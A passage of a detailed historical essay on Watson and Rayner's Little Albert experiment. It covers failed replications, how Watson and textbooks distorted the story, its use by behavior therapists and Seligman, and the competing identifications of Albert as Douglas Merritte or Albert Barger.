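Some people condition more easily than others. Ollendick and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Michelle Craske on traits that might explain this, including a tendency to feel unpleasant emotions, a habit of paying attention to possible threats and a readiness to avoid them. They add that nobody knows which of these traits Albert had.

Watson and Rayner described Albert as stolid, and they expected stronger effects in a less stable child. If their description is accurate, other infants should have been easier to frighten. But it may be inaccurate, or a baby's everyday calmness may be a poor guide to how he reacts to the sound of a hammer striking a steel bar.

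Bregman's numbers allow a rough estimate of how unusual Albert would have to be. If a fraction *p* of infants would have acquired a fear under her procedure, the chance that none of 15 would do so is (1 − *p*)¹⁵. If half of all infants were susceptible, that chance would be about 1 in 33,000. If one in five were, it would be about 3.5 per cent, and if one in ten were, about 21 per cent. Her result therefore makes it very unlikely that her procedure works on most infants, but it may still work on an occasional one. The calculation applies only to her bell, her objects and her few trials, so it can't show what a steel bar would have done.

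If conditioning worked on only one infant in ten, Albert could still have been one of those infants. But it would be a serious problem for Watson's theory, because he proposed that everyone's emotions develop through conditioning.

### Was the first result unsound?

The failed attempts do not show that Albert did not learn to fear the rat. An experiment with a wooden duck and a harmless noise cannot disprove observations made with a live rat and a frightening noise. The reasons to doubt the Albert study come mostly from its own design, especially the lack of a comparison infant.

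The failed attempts make those doubts harder to set aside. A single case without a control becomes more credible when other people get the same result, and here they did not. The failed attempts also did not test Watson and Watson's suggestion that one or two pairings might be enough, since Hagman's single pairing used a sound that frightened almost nobody.

Some of these children may have learned more than the experimenters could see. English, Valentine and Bregman all judged by what the children did, though Bregman's method was more elaborate. In 1927 Harold Jones had reported three infants whose skin responses showed learning that their outward behavior did not. If the same was true of these children, the failures might not count against conditioning in general. But this does little to support Watson and Rayner's result, since they had reported crying and flight, which are hard to miss.

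Ollendick and colleagues describe an experiment that they think would answer the question. The experimenter first shows each child the rat without any noise for three, four or five trials, with at least three children on each schedule. The experimenter then pairs the rat with the noise until the child reliably fears the rat, and afterwards shows the rat alone until the fear fades. If children start to fear the rat only once their own pairings begin, growing older or seeing the rat repeatedly cannot be the cause.

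This design would be much better than testing one baby, but it would not rule out sensitization. Each child would first hear the clang when the pairings began, so a child who had simply become jumpy would show the same change at the same time. The experimenter would still need an unpaired control. Ollendick and colleagues have proposed their study to their universities, which have never allowed it.

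## How the study was retold and what it was used to prove

Watson and Rayner's notes describe an infant who fled from a rat one day and, ten days later, gurgled while leaning away from it. Watson himself was the first to change this account. In many textbooks of the 1960s and 1970s, Albert came to fear everything white and furry, and in some versions Watson then cured him.

### Watson's later versions

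In their 1921 article, Watson and Watson reprinted the trial notes almost word for word up to the session at 11 months 15 days, when Albert cried at the rabbit, the dog and the sealskin coat. They left out the next session, in which they had noticed that his reaction to the rat was weaker and had struck the bar again while showing him the rat, the rabbit and the dog. They also left out the notes from the final session, writing only that the fear of the rat and the transferred fears had lasted through thirty days without experiments, and that the same objects still triggered the transferred fears.

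Anyone who read only this version would think that a rabbit never paired with the noise still frightened Albert a month later. Harris points out that this makes Albert's later reactions to the animals look like a strong generalization effect. Of the things he feared in the final session, only the coat and the Santa Claus mask had never been paired with the noise. The phrase about the same objects was also wrong, since Watson and Rayner did not test him again with cotton wool or anyone's hair. Because this version left out the extra pairings, readers could not tell that his fear had needed refreshing.

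Watson made the opposite cut in *Psychological Care of Infant and Child* (1928), his book of advice for parents. According to Harris, Watson began the story with the pairing of the rabbit and the noise, apparently the one at 11 months 20 days. This makes Albert's later fear of the rat seem to have spread from the rabbit, although he had heard the noise with the rat nine times and with the rabbit once. The 1921 version omits the rabbit's pairing and the 1928 version omits the rat's, so each makes a directly conditioned fear look like a transferred one.

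Watson's later writings always referred readers to the 1921 version rather than the 1920 article, and he retold the story in dozens of magazine articles. In 1920 he and Rayner had conceded that their belief in lasting fears was possibly not well grounded, but within a few years newspapers were printing his claim that conditioning like Albert's causes lifelong problems.

People close to Watson also made errors. Mary Cover Jones, whom he advised, summarised the experiment in 1924 and wrote that Albert feared a "white rabbit", though the rabbit was dark. She added that the fear had not spread to his blocks "and other objects very dissimilar to the rat". Besides the blocks, the only such object in Watson and Rayner's notes from after the conditioning is the paper around the cotton wool.

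### What the textbooks added

Almost at once, textbook authors began inventing objects that Albert had supposedly been shown. Harris found examples in Smith and Guthrie's 1921 introductory text and in others from 1928 and 1930.

Psychologists published three surveys in the 1970s of how textbooks described the experiment. Cornwell and Hobbs published theirs in the British magazine *New Society* in 1976. Prytula, Oster and Davis followed in 1977 with an article on what they called the "rat rabbit" problem, because some authors wrote that Watson had started with a rabbit. Harris discovered both surveys only after finishing his own, which he published in 1979. Most of the accounts he read contained errors, though he named three textbooks that got the story entirely right. His sample was selective, so it cannot show what share of all textbooks got the story wrong.

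Some errors in later accounts were small, such as a wrong age for Albert or a misspelling of Rayner's name. Others changed the evidence. Boring, Langfeld and Weld (1948) wrote that Albert feared a teddy bear, and Whittaker (1965) that he feared a white furry glove. Bernhardt (1953) added an aunt who wore fur. Fear of a teddy bear and a white glove would have been good evidence that Albert's fear depended on an object's resemblance to the rat, but Watson and Rayner ran too few tests to show that.

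Most of the things Albert feared were not white, but many authors wrote that he feared all white, furry things. As late as 2008, a text by Weiten implied that the objects were white and fluffy. Few textbooks mention that he played happily with the hair of two observers.

Other authors invented a happy ending in which Watson removed the fear, and some described the supposed procedure in detail. Watson may have encouraged this unintentionally. In his 1921 account of Albert, he did not mention that the child had left the hospital, and he ended by promising a report on work then under way to remove such fears. A reader could easily assume that Albert was part of that work.

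In *Letting Go of Little Albert*, Harris reports that the invented cure is hard to find in books published since the mid-1980s. Some authors now end their accounts with Jones's treatment of Peter and credit Watson with supervising it as her dissertation, although her dissertation was on something else. Others blame Albert's mother for removing him before Watson could help, although Watson and Rayner had known roughly a month in advance that he would leave.

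### An attempt to correct the books

Harris had repeated one of these errors himself. In his first year of teaching, he followed the assigned textbook and told his students that Albert learned to fear a white rabbit and then a white rat. When he read the original article for a graduate seminar, he was surprised at how little fear Watson and Rayner had produced.

Harris later traced a copy of Watson's film, which a biographer had declared lost, to an unmarked box under a stairwell at the University of Michigan. Publishers wanted stills from it, so he asked to see each author's draft before supplying them. One set of drawings showed Albert growing up to fear toys and dandelions. Harris corrected what he could, but some authors accepted his corrections and still gave the old impression. In his 1997 text, for example, John Santrock wrote that a phobia had "presumably" formed.

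Pictures from the study also led to errors. Harris supplied one publisher with a still of Watson in the Santa Claus mask, and the printed caption described Albert's fear of "white furry objects such as the clown mask". Harris suspects that production staff wrote it without reading the book. He also lent the film to the makers of *Discovering Psychology*, a television course presented by Philip Zimbardo. The programme presented two infants as conditioned by Watson, but the second was a girl who already feared an animal when she came to the laboratory, as Watson's caption in the film made clear.

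Newer teaching materials still present the study as a clean success. In the caption to a photograph credited to Harris, Macmillan's *A Classically Conditioned Fear Response* describes Albert as "terrified" of the rat after conditioning and says his fear spread to rabbits, cotton, a fur coat and Watson in a Santa Claus beard. It does not mention that his reactions were mixed.

Lumen Learning's online textbook *Processes in Classical Conditioning* says the experiments showed how fears can be conditioned. It also names Albert's mother, whose identity historians dispute, and says Watson offered her a dollar, though no record of the offer survives.

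*Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Jeffrey Brown and Christopher Ferguson recently checked whether textbooks are improving. They asked 393 psychology professors which topics introductory textbooks cover badly and chose eleven topics from the 34 replies, including Little Albert. Two raters then scored 16 textbooks from 2018 and 18 from 2023 on a four-point scale that ran from leaving a topic out to covering it without bias.

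The results were mixed. Coverage of video game violence improved, for instance, while coverage of corporal punishment got worse, and more of the newer books dropped the difficult topics. The abstract, reproduced in Stewart-Williams's *Misinformation in Intro Psych Textbooks*, concludes that errors remained common years after researchers had pointed them out. Brown acknowledged that the ratings depend on the judgment of two psychologists. The professors who replied were probably those most annoyed by textbooks.

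Corrections can introduce new mistakes. Dolan writes that historical reviews suggest the experiment was largely unsuccessful, which is fair for the spread of the fear but too harsh for the fear of the rat. Cihon (2020), in *What Happened to Little Albert*, sets out to correct textbook misconceptions but lists the dog among the things that did not frighten Albert at first, though he shrank from it and then cried when it came near. Even Harris, describing the failed experiment with the wooden duck, calls Horace English's daughter his son.

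Cihon also objects that many textbooks still teach that pairing alone produces conditioning. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Rescorla paired some tones with electric shocks in every group of rats he tested, but the rats learned to fear the tone only if a shock was more likely after it than at other times. The usual version of Albert's story, in which he comes to fear the rat because it repeatedly appears with the clang, teaches students the older explanation.

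### Albert as the model of a phobia

The Albert study became especially useful around 1960 to the founders of behavior therapy, which treats psychological problems with methods drawn from research on learning. Its main rival was psychoanalysis, which traced phobias to hidden sexual conflicts. The behavior therapists wanted to show that a phobia is simply a learned fear, but few experiments had produced such a fear.

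Joseph Wolpe, a South African psychiatrist, held that any neutral thing present when a person is frightened can become frightening afterwards. In 1960 he and Stanley Rachman cited Albert as evidence that "it is quite possible for one experience to induce a phobia". Albert's case does not support this, because he cried at the sight of the rat only after it had been paired with the noise seven times.

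Hans Eysenck, a psychologist in London, wrote in the same year that Albert had developed a phobia of white rats "and indeed for all furry animals". In *Fact and Fiction in Psychology* (1965), he compared Albert with Little Hans, a boy whose fear of horses Freud had traced to sexual feelings about his parents. Eysenck dismissed the Hans case as self-serving folklore. But as Harris shows, he embellished Albert's story just as freely, describing Albert as a motherless orphan who was fond of white rats, "used to play with them a lot" and developed a severe phobia.

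These details made the experiment look more impressive. A child who comes to fear rats after loving them has changed far more than one who had only handled a rat in a few tests. Because of latent inhibition, a child who loved rats should also have been harder to condition. Nothing in Watson and Rayner's article supports the story, and Albert's mother was alive.

The therapists had other evidence that phobias can begin with a fright. Vervliet and Boddez cite case reports from 1922 and 1927 that traced phobias to one. But these reports began with people who already had phobias, so they could not show that the fright had caused the phobia. An experiment that followed a child from before the first fright would have been much better evidence, which explains why the Albert study appealed to the therapists so much.

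Behavior therapy did not depend on Albert, however. Wolpe's method was to call up a response incompatible with fear, such as relaxation, while the patient faced the feared thing in small steps. This could work regardless of how the fear had started. Jones had helped Peter without knowing where his fears came from. The therapists needed Albert to support their claim about the origin of phobias, but his reactions were too weak and inconsistent to do so.

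### Seligman's two trials

Martin Seligman used the Albert study in 1971 to argue against Wolpe and Eysenck's theory. He reasoned that if any neutral thing could become the object of a phobia, people should have phobias of all sorts of things. Yet phobias mostly concern a limited set of things, including certain animals, and are hard to get rid of. He explained both facts with his preparedness hypothesis.

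Martin Seligman took the idea of preparedness from experiments on animals. Rats quickly learn to avoid the taste of a food that made them ill, but struggle to learn to avoid a taste that came with a shock to the feet. He called the first connection prepared and the second contraprepared. Applied to people, the theory predicts that fear of a prepared object will form in very few trials and resist extinction, while fear of an unprepared one will form slowly and fade.

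Albert seemed to match the prediction. In Seligman's account, Albert learned to fear the rat in two trials, the fear spread to other furry things but not to his wooden blocks, and it did not extinguish readily. English, by contrast, had failed to make a child afraid of a wooden duck, even after pairing it many times with what Seligman called a startling noise.

Harris compared Seligman's account with the original papers and found errors at each step. Watson and Rayner wrote that Albert needed seven pairings for the complete reaction. Seligman might have argued that two were enough to make him hesitate, but hesitation is much milder than a phobia. There is also little evidence that the fear resisted extinction, since Watson and Rayner thought it needed refreshing after only ten days.

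Seligman's comparison objects were also flawed. The blocks were Albert's familiar toys, and English had attributed his failure to condition fear of a duck to the noise he used, which "failed to evoke fear".

All these mistakes favoured Seligman's theory. Harris notes that they gave it more support than later clinical observations did, including some that Seligman published with Rachman and others. The theory may still be right, and researchers have since tested it with proper comparisons.

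Wolpe cited Albert as evidence that people can learn to fear anything, and Seligman later cited him as evidence that they can learn to fear only some things. Both relied on the same exaggerated account, in which Albert's fear was strong, spread widely and lasted. Watson and Rayner conditioned one child with one kind of object before testing whether the fear spread to other things, so the experiment could not have decided between the two theories even if it had fully succeeded. Deciding between them would have required conditioning another child with an unfamiliar object without fur.

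### Why the story kept changing

Cornwell and Hobbs suggested that the errors may have arisen because textbook authors relied too much on other textbooks, or because they wanted to show Watson in a good light and make the study believable to students.

Copying clearly explains some of the errors. Harris describes a 1992 text in which Albert is a patient in a hospital where Watson worked. He suspects that its authors had seen only a quotation about Albert being taken "from the hospital" and did not know that he lived there. But copying alone would make accounts steadily worse, and Robert Woodworth's became more accurate. In the 1934 edition of his textbook, Albert was first conditioned to fear a rabbit. The 1940 edition corrected this to a rat and added that the fear spread to similar objects, but it was also less critical of Watson's theory.

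The needs of teaching explain more of the changes. To illustrate generalization, an author needs a reaction that spreads along one obvious dimension, such as whiteness or furriness. Albert's reactions followed no such pattern, so authors changed the objects in their accounts to fit the lesson. Students may also find a rat frightening without any training, so one 1993 text described the animal as a tame pet to make Albert's fear of it look irrational.

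In 1974 the historian Franz Samelson argued that disciplines acquire origin myths, stories that make present-day theories look like the natural outcome of a long tradition. He thought these myths attract students and give a field a past, and that they arise as by-products of teaching rather than as deliberate frauds. Harris applied this idea to Albert and found that new groups of psychologists rediscovered the experiment every five or ten years, each to support its own theory.

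Treating the story as a myth seems to explain the retellings by Eysenck and Seligman well, since they were arguing for new theories, but it explains a misspelled name or an invented aunt less well. It also doesn't predict which details will change. Still, it explains why the changes so often made the result look stronger. Careless copying should sometimes have made it look weaker, for example by leaving out the rabbit or reporting that Albert was unafraid of the dog.

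By 2011 Harris had given up correcting textbooks and thought historians should study what the myths do for psychologists. In his view, Albert's story lets psychologists believe that they can impose order on a confusing world and that their authority comes from the laboratory. It also presents Watson as a lone scientist whose perfect experiment was cut short by an ungrateful mother. Harris found that accounts of Peter are simplified in the same way, and rarely mention that his sister had died, his father had no job and his parents feared they could not feed the family.

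Harris's account of the myth is persuasive, but it is less clear that correcting it is futile. He says the invented cure largely disappeared after critics pointed out Albert's departure, and he thinks his 1979 article may have helped. Students who learn why psychologists wanted a cure for Albert also need to know that he never received one.

### The case for the study as a starting point

Vervliet and Boddez defended the study on its hundredth anniversary, while acknowledging that it had a single subject and "only crude measurements". They considered it important because Watson and Rayner extended Pavlov's method from salivation in dogs to human emotion, and proposed treating fears with the same principles that had produced them. The four treatments that Watson and Rayner suggested but never tried anticipate much of modern therapy for anxiety, including repeated exposure and watching someone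 else handle the feared thing.

This defence separates the procedure from the theory behind it. Vervliet and Boddez point out that researchers still use Pavlov's procedure, although they have abandoned his explanation of conditioning. In the same way, laboratories can go on pairing neutral pictures with mild shocks even if Watson was wrong about Albert and about the three inborn emotions. On this view, errors in the retelling matter less, because later researchers have not had to rely on one infant's behaviour.

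Vervliet and Boddez make a good argument for the study's influence, but they sometimes claim more. They write that the study "proved" that fears can develop through mere pairings, but a study of one child with no unpaired control could not prove this. They also report that Albert left the hospital because he was adopted, while Watson and Rayner wrote only that he was taken from the hospital.

Vervliet and Boddez's history also makes the link between the Albert study and modern laboratories look less direct than the anniversary suggests. They date the start of the human fear conditioning laboratory to Harold Jones's experiments with electric current. In the 1930s, researchers turned from treating fears to testing Pavlov's principles on people, and the field grew rapidly only in the late 1990s. By then Mark Bouton had shown how extinguished fears return, and Joseph LeDoux had traced fear learning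 in the brains of rats.

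## Who Albert was, and the charges against Watson

Nobody knew what had become of Albert, so textbook authors could invent endings for his story. Watson and Rayner did not give his full name, and Watson burned his papers late in life. Two teams have since searched census returns, birth records and hospital files. Beck and colleagues proposed a boy named Douglas Merritte in 2009, and Powell and colleagues proposed one named Albert Barger in 2014. The boys were born within a day of each other, and both their mothers worked as wet nurses at the Harriet Lane Home. Merritte had a severe brain disorder and died at six, while Barger was a healthy baby and lived to be 87.

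Albert's identity affects how one judges Watson. If Albert was Merritte, Watson frightened a brain-damaged infant and told his readers that the child was healthy.

### Dating the sessions

Both teams had to work out when the sessions took place. The main evidence is a letter of 5 December 1919, in which Watson thanked the university's president, Frank Goodnow, for the money to buy film and said he would begin as soon as the weather grew warmer. The film shows Albert at 8 months 26 days, his age at his first session, so Beck and colleagues placed that session within a week of the letter. Albert would then have been born between 2 and 16 March 1919.

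The letter does not give the exact day of the first session. Watson may have dictated it some days before it was typed, or he may already have started filming. But Powell (2011), in *Little Albert, lost or found*, argued that the timing was a problem for identifying Merritte as Albert. Merritte was 8 months 26 days old on 5 December. The weather was cold that day, so the first session probably came later, when he was too old to be Albert.

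Fridlund and colleagues replied by working out when the sessions took place. Watson and Rayner wrote that thirty days passed between the last two sessions (though they also wrote thirty-one), and in that time Albert aged by a month and a day. Fridlund and colleagues thought this was possible only if the earlier session fell in February of a leap year. If so, counting back puts the first session no later than 5 December.

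Powell and colleagues worked out Barger's dates and showed that this argument is mistaken. The interval between the sessions depends on the number of days between the dates on which Albert turned eleven months and twelve months old. A baby born in the first four weeks of March 1919 reached these ages in February and March 1920, 29 days apart. Such a baby would be 11 months 20 days old and then 12 months 21 days old exactly thirty days later, even if the earlier session fell in March. The calculation therefore shows only that Albert was born in March 1919, as both candidates were.

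Whichever candidate was Albert, the last session took place at the end of March 1920, although the article appeared in the February issue. Beck and colleagues asked librarians when their copies had arrived. The earliest date stamp they found, at Cornell, is from 23 August 1920, though the year may be 1921. Harvard seems to have received the first five issues of the volume together. In December 1922 Watson told a colleague that the issues "now come out on time", which implies that earlier ones had not. Watson was the journal's editor, and Beck and colleagues found no sign that anyone had reviewed the article, so he could have added it late.

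The film money also suggests that the journal issue came out late. The university approved the money on 19 November 1919, and Albert's last session came 3 months and 25 days after his first. If Watson used this money to film the first session, the last took place in mid-March 1920 or later.

### Douglas Merritte

Beck and colleagues looked for Albert's mother in the federal census of 2 January 1920, which listed 379 people living at the hospital. It described none of them as wet nurses but three women as "foster mothers". The first, Ethel Carter, was Black, and Albert appears white in the film. The second, Pearl Barger, had a surname that matched the "B" in "Albert B.", but several hundred hours of searching produced no evidence that she had a child. The third, Arvilla Merritte, had given birth to a boy at Johns Hopkins on 9 March 1919.

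Arvilla apparently invented her husband to hide that she was unmarried. The researchers used her maiden name to trace a grandson, Gary Irons, who became a co-author. He confirmed that she had worked at the Harriet Lane Home and named the baby Douglas.

Beck and colleagues calculated the odds that a wet nurse's child would match Albert by chance. If half of the wet nurses' children were boys, half were white, and births were spread evenly over the year, only one child in 104 would be a white boy born in the right two weeks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pearl Barger's son, whom they had failed to find, also turned out to match on all three points.

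They also had a portrait of Douglas, which his half-sister had found in a trunk after Arvilla's death. William Rodriguez of the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology compared it with stills from the film. He saw similarities and said that the two could be the same child. Because babies' faces change so fast, the comparison could have ruled Douglas out but could not show that he was Albert.

The most obvious objection was the name. Beck and colleagues suggested that Watson had made up "Albert B." from John Albert Broadus, the Baptist minister Watson's mother had named him after. This is possible, but Albert was a common name. Their own article mentions that Rayner's middle name was Alberta and that Arvilla's elder son was Maurice Albert, so it would be easy to find a source for the pseudonym whoever the baby was.

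### The claim that Albert was neurologically impaired

Merritte died of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, in May 1925. His death certificate gave 1922 as the year the illness began, so Beck and colleagues at first assumed he had been well when Watson tested him. Alan Fridlund, who had trained as a clinical psychologist, thought Merritte might already have been ill in 1919, and when he watched the film he was struck by how little Albert responded.

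Fridlund and colleagues listed what seemed abnormal in the film. Albert never smiled, rarely looked at the adults beside him, and scooped at his blocks instead of picking them up between thumb and finger, as a baby of nearly nine months should. Fridlund then showed the film to William Goldie, the pediatric neurologist, without telling him who the baby was. Goldie suspected autism, mental retardation or a disease of the brain's white matter. A third viewer, the psychologist Jill Waterman, thought Albert's behavior suggested either a developmental disorder or severe deprivation.

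The viewings were less blind than this suggests, because Fridlund had told Goldie that the infant's "cognitive and neurological status was uncertain", and a doctor who hears that will look for something wrong. Waterman's second suggestion also favors an explanation other than disease, since Albert had spent nearly his whole life in a hospital.

The medical file that Gary Irons then obtained showed that Douglas had been ill almost from birth. He returned to the hospital at six weeks with a staring expression and trembling arms. Physicians injected dye into the fluid-filled spaces of his brain and found none of it in the fluid around his lower spine, which meant that the flow was blocked. They repeated these punctures eight times by the end of June. One puncture gave him a bacterial infection of the brain and its lining, as a physician later acknowledged in the file. An X-ray on 6 December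 1919 showed "very marked hydrocephalus", and two weeks later an eye specialist found that his optic nerves had wasted.

Fridlund and colleagues treated the match between the film and the file as evidence that Albert was Merritte. They also checked whether Merritte had been available for the sessions. Of the 576 days between his birth and Watson's dismissal, they ruled out 407, because the university had not yet paid for the film, Watson or Rayner was away, or the child was acutely ill or being treated. Every session fell on one of the remaining 169 days.

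This check shows very little, since most of the conditions concern the adults and the film money, and any baby of the same age would meet them. It also allowed dates after Merritte had left the hospital. His mother took him away on 24 March 1920 against medical advice, and if he was Albert, the last session fell on 30 March. Fridlund and colleagues suggest that she may have kept him in her room at the hospital. Powell and colleagues reply that there is no evidence for this, and that a mother who meant to stay another week would be unlikely to have refused the care her son was receiving.

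### What the film shows of Albert's health

Powell and colleagues found abilities in the same film that Fridlund's team had not mentioned. Albert picks up a small marble neatly between thumb and finger and turns his palm upward to examine a dog's paw. He also crawls on his hands and feet, which suggests that he would soon walk, but the Irons family said that Douglas never did.

Douglas's sight is an even greater difficulty for the claim that he was Albert. On 28 November 1919, a week before the first session would have taken place, a physician wrote that Douglas "does not appear to see, does not follow objects". Fridlund and colleagues argue that he kept some vision, because his pupils still reacted to light nine months later. But pupils can react even when a person cannot make out objects, and the physician who noted the reaction thought the boy "totally blind". A child who could not make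 out objects would have had great trouble picking up a marble.

The rest of the evidence for impairment comes from things Albert does not do on film. He appears in 34 clips averaging nine seconds each, which Watson presumably chose to show his reactions to animals and objects. Clips chosen for that purpose would not show him smiling at his mother or babbling in his cot, and the film is silent anyway.

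Diagnosing infants from film is also unreliable. Powell and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which a pediatrician watched home videos of babies aged eight to ten months. The pediatrician recognized 14 of the 15 who were later diagnosed with autism, but also judged 8 of 15 normal babies to be autistic. A positive judgment was therefore less than twice as likely for an autistic baby as for a normal one. Goldie's opinion deserves some weight, but a viewer could easily make this kind of mistake about a calm baby raised in a hospital.

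### Albert Barger

Powell and colleagues worked with a professional genealogist, Christopher Smithson, and returned to Pearl Barger. According to a family history posted online, a Pearl Barger had married Charles Martinek in 1921 and had a son called Albert, nicknamed "Bubbles". Charles preferred the surname Martin, and the Baltimore birth index listed a child of Charles and Pearl Martin in 1919, two years before the wedding. They then used the 1940 census to find the son, William Albert Martin, who had died in 2007.

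His niece, Dorothy Parthree, supported their request to see his hospital file. An archivist had told Beck that the patient records were gone, but the file still existed. It showed that Pearl had worked as a wet nurse at the Harriet Lane Home from 14 May 1919 to 31 March 1920. The staff had recorded her son's name as Albert Barger.

| | Albert B. | Douglas Merritte | Albert Barger |
|---|---|---|---|
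| Birth date | About 2 to 16 March 1919, by estimate | 9 March 1919 | 10 March 1919 in the hospital file; 9 March on the birth certificate |
| Weight near nine months | 21 lb | 14 lb 15 oz | 21 lb 15 oz |
| Weight near eleven months | 21 lb, in Watson's later accounts | 16 lb 8 oz | 24 lb 8 oz |
| Age on leaving the hospital | 12 months 21 days | 12 months 15 days | 12 months 21 days |
| Health | "Healthy from birth" | Hydrocephalus, brain infection, measles | Mostly good; diarrhea, measles, an ear infection, a cough |
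| Sight | Sees and picks up a marble | Physicians doubted that he could see | No defect reported |
| Movement | Crawls on hands and feet | Never walked, by family account | Stood up holding on to his crib at nine months |
| Head circumference near nine months | About 46.1 cm, estimated from film | 46.5 cm, rising to 48 cm three weeks later | Not measured at that age |
| Afterwards | Adopted out of town, according to Watson | Stayed with his mother; died in 1925 | Grew up with his mother; died in 2007 |

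The weights are the clearest difference. In a sample of 100 white American infants from the period, the average nine-month-old weighed 18.2 pounds, and about two thirds were within a pound and a half of that. Albert was unusually heavy and Merritte dangerously light. Even Goldie, who believed the child on film was ill, called him "a chubby little kid". Barger was 15 ounces heavier than Albert's published weight, about what one would expect if Watson had rounded down or used a weight from some days earlier.

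The date of Albert's departure is nearly as strong evidence that he was Barger. Watson and Rayner wrote that Albert left on the day of the last tests, at 12 months 21 days, and Barger left at exactly that age. This match is useful separate evidence because it does not depend on the letter of 5 December. It is exact only if Barger was born on 10 March, since by his birth certificate he was a day older. But Watson would probably have used the hospital's date, which was 10 March, and Barger's family also gave that date as his birthday.

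Head size supports neither side, though Fridlund and colleagues counted it in Merritte's favor. They estimated Albert's head from the film, using his toy blocks for scale, and came within 1 per cent of a measurement of Merritte's head. But the size of the blocks was also an estimate, and an error of a sixtieth of an inch would change the result by as much as the difference between the two heads. Merritte's head was also growing fast. If it grew steadily between the two measurements in the table, it would have been about 47.4 cm around on 5 December, over a centimeter larger than Albert's.

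The name "Albert B." fits Barger without further explanation. Powell and colleagues also checked whether psychologists of the time hid their subjects' names. Of the thirteen articles that discussed individual subjects in the 1920 volume containing the Albert article, five printed full names, five apparently used initials or shortened names, and only three kept the subjects anonymous. Watson wrote about his own sons as "B." and "Jimmie".

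### What does not fit

Watson wrote in the mid-1920s that an out-of-town family had adopted Albert soon after the experiment. This fits neither boy, since both stayed with their mothers. Powell and colleagues suggest that friends or relatives may have looked after Barger until his parents married in 1921. Or Watson may have been wrong, as he was about other details when he retold the story.

Barger was not quite "healthy from birth" either. He caught measles in late January 1920, then had an ear infection and a persistent cough. By Barger's dates, Watson and Rayner first paired the rat with the noise on 13 February, and the next day the staff noted that he was still coughing. These were common illnesses, and the staff called his condition "excellent" when he left, but Watson and Rayner did not mention that he had recently been ill.

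Albert was reportedly stolid, which is a better argument that he was Merritte. The staff described Barger in December as "active and bright", which does not sound like the same child, although a lively baby may be hard to upset. Merritte's file does not mention crying after June 1919, but he had cried loudly and often before then, whereas Albert's mother and the attendants said they had never seen Albert afraid or in a rage.

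Albert's departure also fits Barger less well than Merritte. Watson and Rayner knew about a month ahead that Albert would leave, and Merritte's physicians had planned to discharge him on 31 March. According to Barger's file, however, his mother, Pearl, "suddenly decided to leave the hospital". Barger could still fit if everyone knew that Pearl's job would end that spring, and she then left earlier or more abruptly than planned.

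Albert may have been a third baby. The census recorded only who lived at the hospital on a single day, and Beck and colleagues thought that up to four wet nurses might have lived there at once. Another candidate would need to have left the hospital at exactly the right age and weighed about 21 pounds at nine months, which is not impossible.

On this evidence Albert was very probably Barger. Anyone who believes he was Merritte has to reject what Watson and Rayner wrote about his name, weight, health and day of departure, but trust what they wrote about his age and his mother's job. They also have to explain how a nearly blind and underweight baby looks plump on film and picks up a marble. The main evidence against Barger is a remark about adoption that Watson made several years later. The evidence for Barger is still circumstantial, since no one has found a document by Watson or Rayner that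 names the child, and Barger's childhood photographs may have burned in a house fire.

### The argument in 2020

In May 2020, *History of Psychology*, which had published Fridlund and colleagues' article in 2012, published *Journals, Referees, and Gatekeepers in the Dispute Over Little Albert, 2009-2014* (Harris, 2020). Harris argued that the case for Merritte rested on questionable logic and selective reporting of data. He used unpublished letters and editorial exchanges to show how the claims had reached print. He saw peer review as having become a negotiation between psychologists and historians who judged evidence by different standards. He thought that journalists and textbook authors had done some good by publicizing both sides.

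In *The Little Albert controversy*, Digdon (2020) attributed the mistakes of careful researchers to confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that supports what one already believes, and overconfidence, which makes logical errors seem reasonable. In *Watson's alleged Little Albert scandal*, Digdon, Powell and Smithson (2014) had already identified one such error. Beck and colleagues had called Merritte's identity as Albert a strongly supported hypothesis, but the abstract of the 2012 article stated that Albert "was" Merritte. Once its authors took this for granted, they treated every conflict between Merritte's file and Watson's description of Albert as evidence that Watson had lied, although the same conflicts were also evidence that they had the wrong baby.

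Fridlund, Beck and colleagues (2020), in *The case for Douglas Merritte*, rejected both criticisms. They complained that Harris had accused them of withholding evidence and had blamed failures of peer review for their work being published. They called their critics' claims "incautious and expedient", attributed the charge of bias to problems in the critics' own scholarship, and said Merritte was still the best match for the "extremely phlegmatic" baby Watson had described.

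Fridlund and colleagues can fairly object if critics offer psychological explanations for their errors before showing that they are errors. Digdon's psychological explanation could also apply to her own side, since she had helped to find Barger. But the weights and discharge dates come from hospital records made at the time, and they favor Barger regardless of anyone's motives. Albert's phlegmatic temperament does not outweigh this evidence, because many healthy babies are phlegmatic. Science News' *Psychology has struggled for a century to make sense of the mind* still lists Albert's identity and neurological condition among the details in dispute.

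### Barger's dislike of animals

Watson and Rayner had speculated that Albert might still fear furry things as an adult. Powell and colleagues doubted that the conditioning had worked well and predicted that Barger, the man they found, would have no such fear. They were surprised when his niece told them that he had disliked dogs, and animals in general. His relatives shut their dogs in another room when he visited. He hated barking and sometimes covered his ears when he heard it.

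Barger's aversion to dogs may not have come from the dog that barked three times in Albert's face. His niece described dislike more than fear, and his wife used to tease him about it. He was also a very neat man who may have found animals messy. He told his niece it was because as a boy he had seen his own dog killed in an accident. A child with a strong fear of furry animals would be unlikely to keep a dog, so if the story is true, any fear left from the laboratory was probably weak by then.

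Even without this story, Barger's dislike of dogs would prove nothing about the conditioning. Plenty of people dislike dogs without having been conditioned to fear animals as babies. To show that the conditioning caused his dislike, we would need to know how he would have felt about dogs without the experiment, and one man's life cannot provide that comparison. Nobody recorded how he reacted to animals in the years just after he left the hospital, and he may not have been Albert at all. The Irons family had no stories of Douglas being afraid of furry things or loud noises, but that is equally uninformative, since he died at six.

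The rest of Barger's life gives no clear sign of damage. His niece described an easygoing man who loved music, sang well and worked for several years as an airline salesman. He once had a "nervous breakdown", when a business venture had failed and his marriage was ending in divorce, but he and his former wife remained best friends. As far as his niece knew, he never learned that he had spent his first year in a hospital. She was sorry that he died before the researchers found him, because she thought the story would have fascinated him.

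### Fraud and the use of a sick child

The most serious charges against Watson depend on Albert having been Merritte. Fridlund and colleagues argued that Watson knowingly frightened a neurologically damaged infant and then described him as healthy. They had no document to prove this, and Merritte's medical file does not mention Watson, so they argued from circumstances. Watson tested the baby repeatedly and considered himself an expert on infants. His laboratory was next door to the hospital, which was a leading center for treating hydrocephalus. They found it hard to believe that nobody had told him about the baby's condition.

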